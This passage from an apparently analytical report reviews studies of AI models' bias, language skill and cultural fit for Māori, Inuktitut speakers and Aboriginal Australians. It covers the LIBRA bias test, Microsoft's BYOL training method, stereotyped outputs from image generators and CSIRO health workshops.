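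The cases are also weaker evidence about Māori than their number suggests. About 73% concern age, and only 10.65%, or roughly 17,900, concern race or ethnicity of any kind. The published results give one bias figure for each model, covering all eight types of group, so they don't show how it treats Māori. The researchers acknowledge that some cases don't really concern the intended group, but argue that this affects all the models alike.

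A repeat of the test used language from young New Zealanders. RoBERTa-large interpreted 9.52% of the local words correctly, and Llama 3 interpreted 4.76% correctly. These percentages match two words and one word out of 21, so the list may have been very short and the difference between the models is probably meaningless.

LIBRA thus measures stereotyping and vocabulary, which is one part of language skill. The models tested date from 2018 to 2024, and the version of Llama 3 was small, so the scores don't show how current models perform. The test would be worth repeating on current models, preferably with separate results for bias and vocabulary and for each ethnic group.

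### Skill in Māori and Inuktitut

Small models were still poor at Māori in 2024. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, an undated paper from the University of Waikato, describes trials of open models from 2019 to 2024 that the researchers could run on their own computers in Hamilton. They wanted to know whether Māori could have models under their own control. The paper prints sample answers instead of scores.

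Most of the models' answers were useless. A version of Llama 2 that the researchers had trained on Māori text wrote in Māori that the Treaty of Waitangi was an 1840 agreement between the governments of India and Asia. Asked about the benefits of school, it repeated the word *momo* over and over. Mistral 7B gave some information about tribes and mythology, but in English. When the researchers then gave several models a Māori document to consult, the models often answered "I dont know" or produced nonsense. The best results came from a narrower task, in which a translation model learned to replace doubled vowels with macrons almost perfectly.

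The trials also showed that the models communities could run themselves at the time, without sending anything overseas, were the least able to speak Māori. The paper's introduction says that other AI models had become highly proficient in the language, and regards this as a loss of Māori control over it.

Microsoft researchers have since shown that a small model can do much better. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, sort languages by the amount of text available online. They class Māori as "low-resource", a category for languages with between 5 million and 2 billion words. For such languages they begin with a general multilingual model and adapt it in three steps:

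1. They continue its training on Māori web pages, English educational pages and machine translations of such pages into Māori. A language model first rewrites the text to make it clearer and to remove harmful material.
2. They train it to follow instructions, many of which are also machine translations.
3. They merge the result with the original model, so that it gains Māori without losing its other abilities.

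The merging is simple arithmetic on the models' parameters:

$$M = G + \alpha\,(G_{\text{chat}} - G) + \beta\,(E - G)$$

$G$ is the general model, $G_{\text{chat}}$ is its chat version and $E$ is the Māori version. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how much of each to add.

The method improved results in Māori and in Chichewa, a language of Malawi, by about 12% on average over strong multilingual models across 12 benchmarks. The Māori model with 4 billion parameters beat Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion. Microsoft has released the models and code, and a 4-billion-parameter model can run on an ordinary graphics card, so a Māori organisation could run one itself, though it would have had no control over how Microsoft trained it.

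To choose a translation system, the researchers use GPT-4.1 to generate 1,250 English sentences, translate each into Māori and back, and check whether the meaning has survived. This is cheap and needs no Māori speakers. But every sentence in such a test starts in English, so the test covers only things that people would be likely to say in English. A system could pass without translating a single sentence about tikanga. The test also compares only the English texts, so it wouldn't detect Māori with an English structure, which Te Hiku Media's audit of FLEURS found even in the work of professional translators.

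Zamir and colleagues place Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada, in the lowest category, with at most 5 million words online, which they consider too little to train a model. They instead use software to translate a question into English, have an English-language model answer it, and translate the answer back. Their translation system scored about 4 points higher than a commercial one on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches one by a human. Answers obtained this way were about 14% more accurate than those the model gave when working directly in Inuktitut.

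This could be very useful to someone who wants to read about diabetes in Inuktitut, but the content of every answer comes from the English-language model. If an elder asks how relatives should share the meat from a hunt, the reply may be in good Inuktitut but describe customs from elsewhere. The Inuktitut result is the only Canadian one among these language-model studies, and it doesn't extend to First Nations or Métis languages.

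The team had people translate Global MMLU-Lite, a set of multiple-choice questions, into Māori and Inuktitut, and released the translations, which other researchers can now use to compare newer models. These comparisons will measure how well models understand and answer exam questions in those languages, but not whether their advice suits the people who speak them.

### Pictures of an Aboriginal home

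Stereotypes are easier to see in pictures. In May 2024, Leaver and Srdarov, two researchers at Curtin University, gave 55 short prompts to five image generators: Adobe Firefly, Dream Studio, Dall-E 3, Meta AI and Midjourney. They kept the default settings and saved the first image or images from each prompt, about 700 in total. *‘Australiana’ images made by AI are racist and full of tired cliches* describes the results.

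Meta AI drew a suburban brick home with a lawn and a swimming pool when prompted for "an Australian's house", and a grass-roofed hut on red dirt with a fire pit in front when prompted for "an Aboriginal Australian's house". All five image generators tested showed a similar contrast. None of the images of Australian mothers showed a First Nations woman unless the prompt asked for one, and all the Australian fathers were white.

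The researchers repeated the house prompts on 10 August 2025, three days after OpenAI released GPT-5. ChatGPT drew an Australian's house realistically, in red brick, and an Aboriginal Australian's house as a cartoonish hut in the outback, with a fire and dot paintings in the sky.

The two images show that a new model still produced the stereotype, but not how often. The same result could have come from a generator that drew the hut every time or from one that drew it a third of the time. Measuring the frequency would require perhaps 50 images per prompt from each tool. GPT-5 is also no longer current, so the finding shouldn't be used to describe the image generators of late 2026.

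The study measures stereotyping more directly than the text studies do, since anyone can compare the two houses. It also touches on a norm about showing images of people who have died. Leaver and Srdarov chose not to publish the images of "typical Aboriginal Australian families", partly because the generators might have drawn on pictures of such people, but they didn't test whether the generators had any similar safeguard. A generator that drew Aboriginal families in ordinary brick houses would pass the stereotype test, but it might still produce a portrait of a man who died last week without any check that his family had agreed.

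### Health: needs, but no test results

The Australian evidence on health care, where mistakes could do the most harm, comes from workshops CSIRO held with health leaders and workers. Drawing on these workshops, CSIRO announced in October 2025 that it and its Indigenous partners "have found" that AI could improve health care in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities. The announcement describes no trial of a system and gives no figures on accuracy or on patients' health.

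The participants' first priority was for communities to understand how AI works, what data it uses and how it can help with everyday care. The lead author, Andrew Goodman, an Iningai man and CSIRO scientist, said existing AI frameworks were too general and lacked enough detail about cultural diversity. CSIRO describes the findings as early.

A clinic could test the first priority quite easily by asking patients who had used a health chatbot where their information had gone and who could see it. If most of them got it wrong, the clinic would have a problem that medical accuracy scores would not reveal. But the workshops can't establish whether any chatbot on the market is safe for a clinic's patients.

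### Fluent and polite, but wrong

Good language skills and low bias help a model serve a people well, but neither is good evidence that the model fits their norms. The burial question illustrates this. Suppose a member of the hapū asks in Māori who decides where her brother will be buried, and wants to know what tikanga requires. The three answers below are invented.

| Answer | Language | Stereotyping | Fit with the hapū's norm |
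|---|---|---|---|
| In perfect Māori: the executor decides | Good | None | Poor |
| In clumsy Māori: the wider family talks it through, including his partner and children | Poor | None | Good |
| In perfect Māori: Māori families always take the body home by force | Good | Severe | Poor |

The first answer would do well on every kind of test that researchers have run on these systems, yet it doesn't answer her question.

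A model can also get a low bias score because its language skills are poor. A model that picked its answers at random would have a bias of zero. In LIBRA, GPT-2 was among the least biased models and also the worst at telling a sensible sentence from an unrelated one. Pang and colleagues found that models with better language skills tended to show more bias, which they attribute to those models reproducing their training data more accurately.

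LIBRA-style bias tests score a model higher for treating groups as interchangeable, which conflicts with recognising customary norms that belong to particular groups. For example, a model that accurately reflects mourning customs in central Australia should assign a higher probability to "After her grandfather died, the family stopped saying his name" when the family is Arrernte than when it is of English descent. The test would count that difference as bias.

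Norms and stereotypes are both beliefs that a group behaves in a certain way, but they differ in where the belief comes from and how the model uses it. The people concerned teach a norm as their own, with its exceptions, while a stereotype such as the grass hut comes from outsiders' pictures. A model can still turn a real norm into a stereotype by applying it to every Aboriginal family. An evaluator therefore needs both tests, and training a model to do better on one could make it worse on the other.

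Vocabulary tests also don't measure whether a model gives good advice. A model can define *tapu* correctly, gaining a point on a test like LIBRA's, and still give bad advice about a burial.
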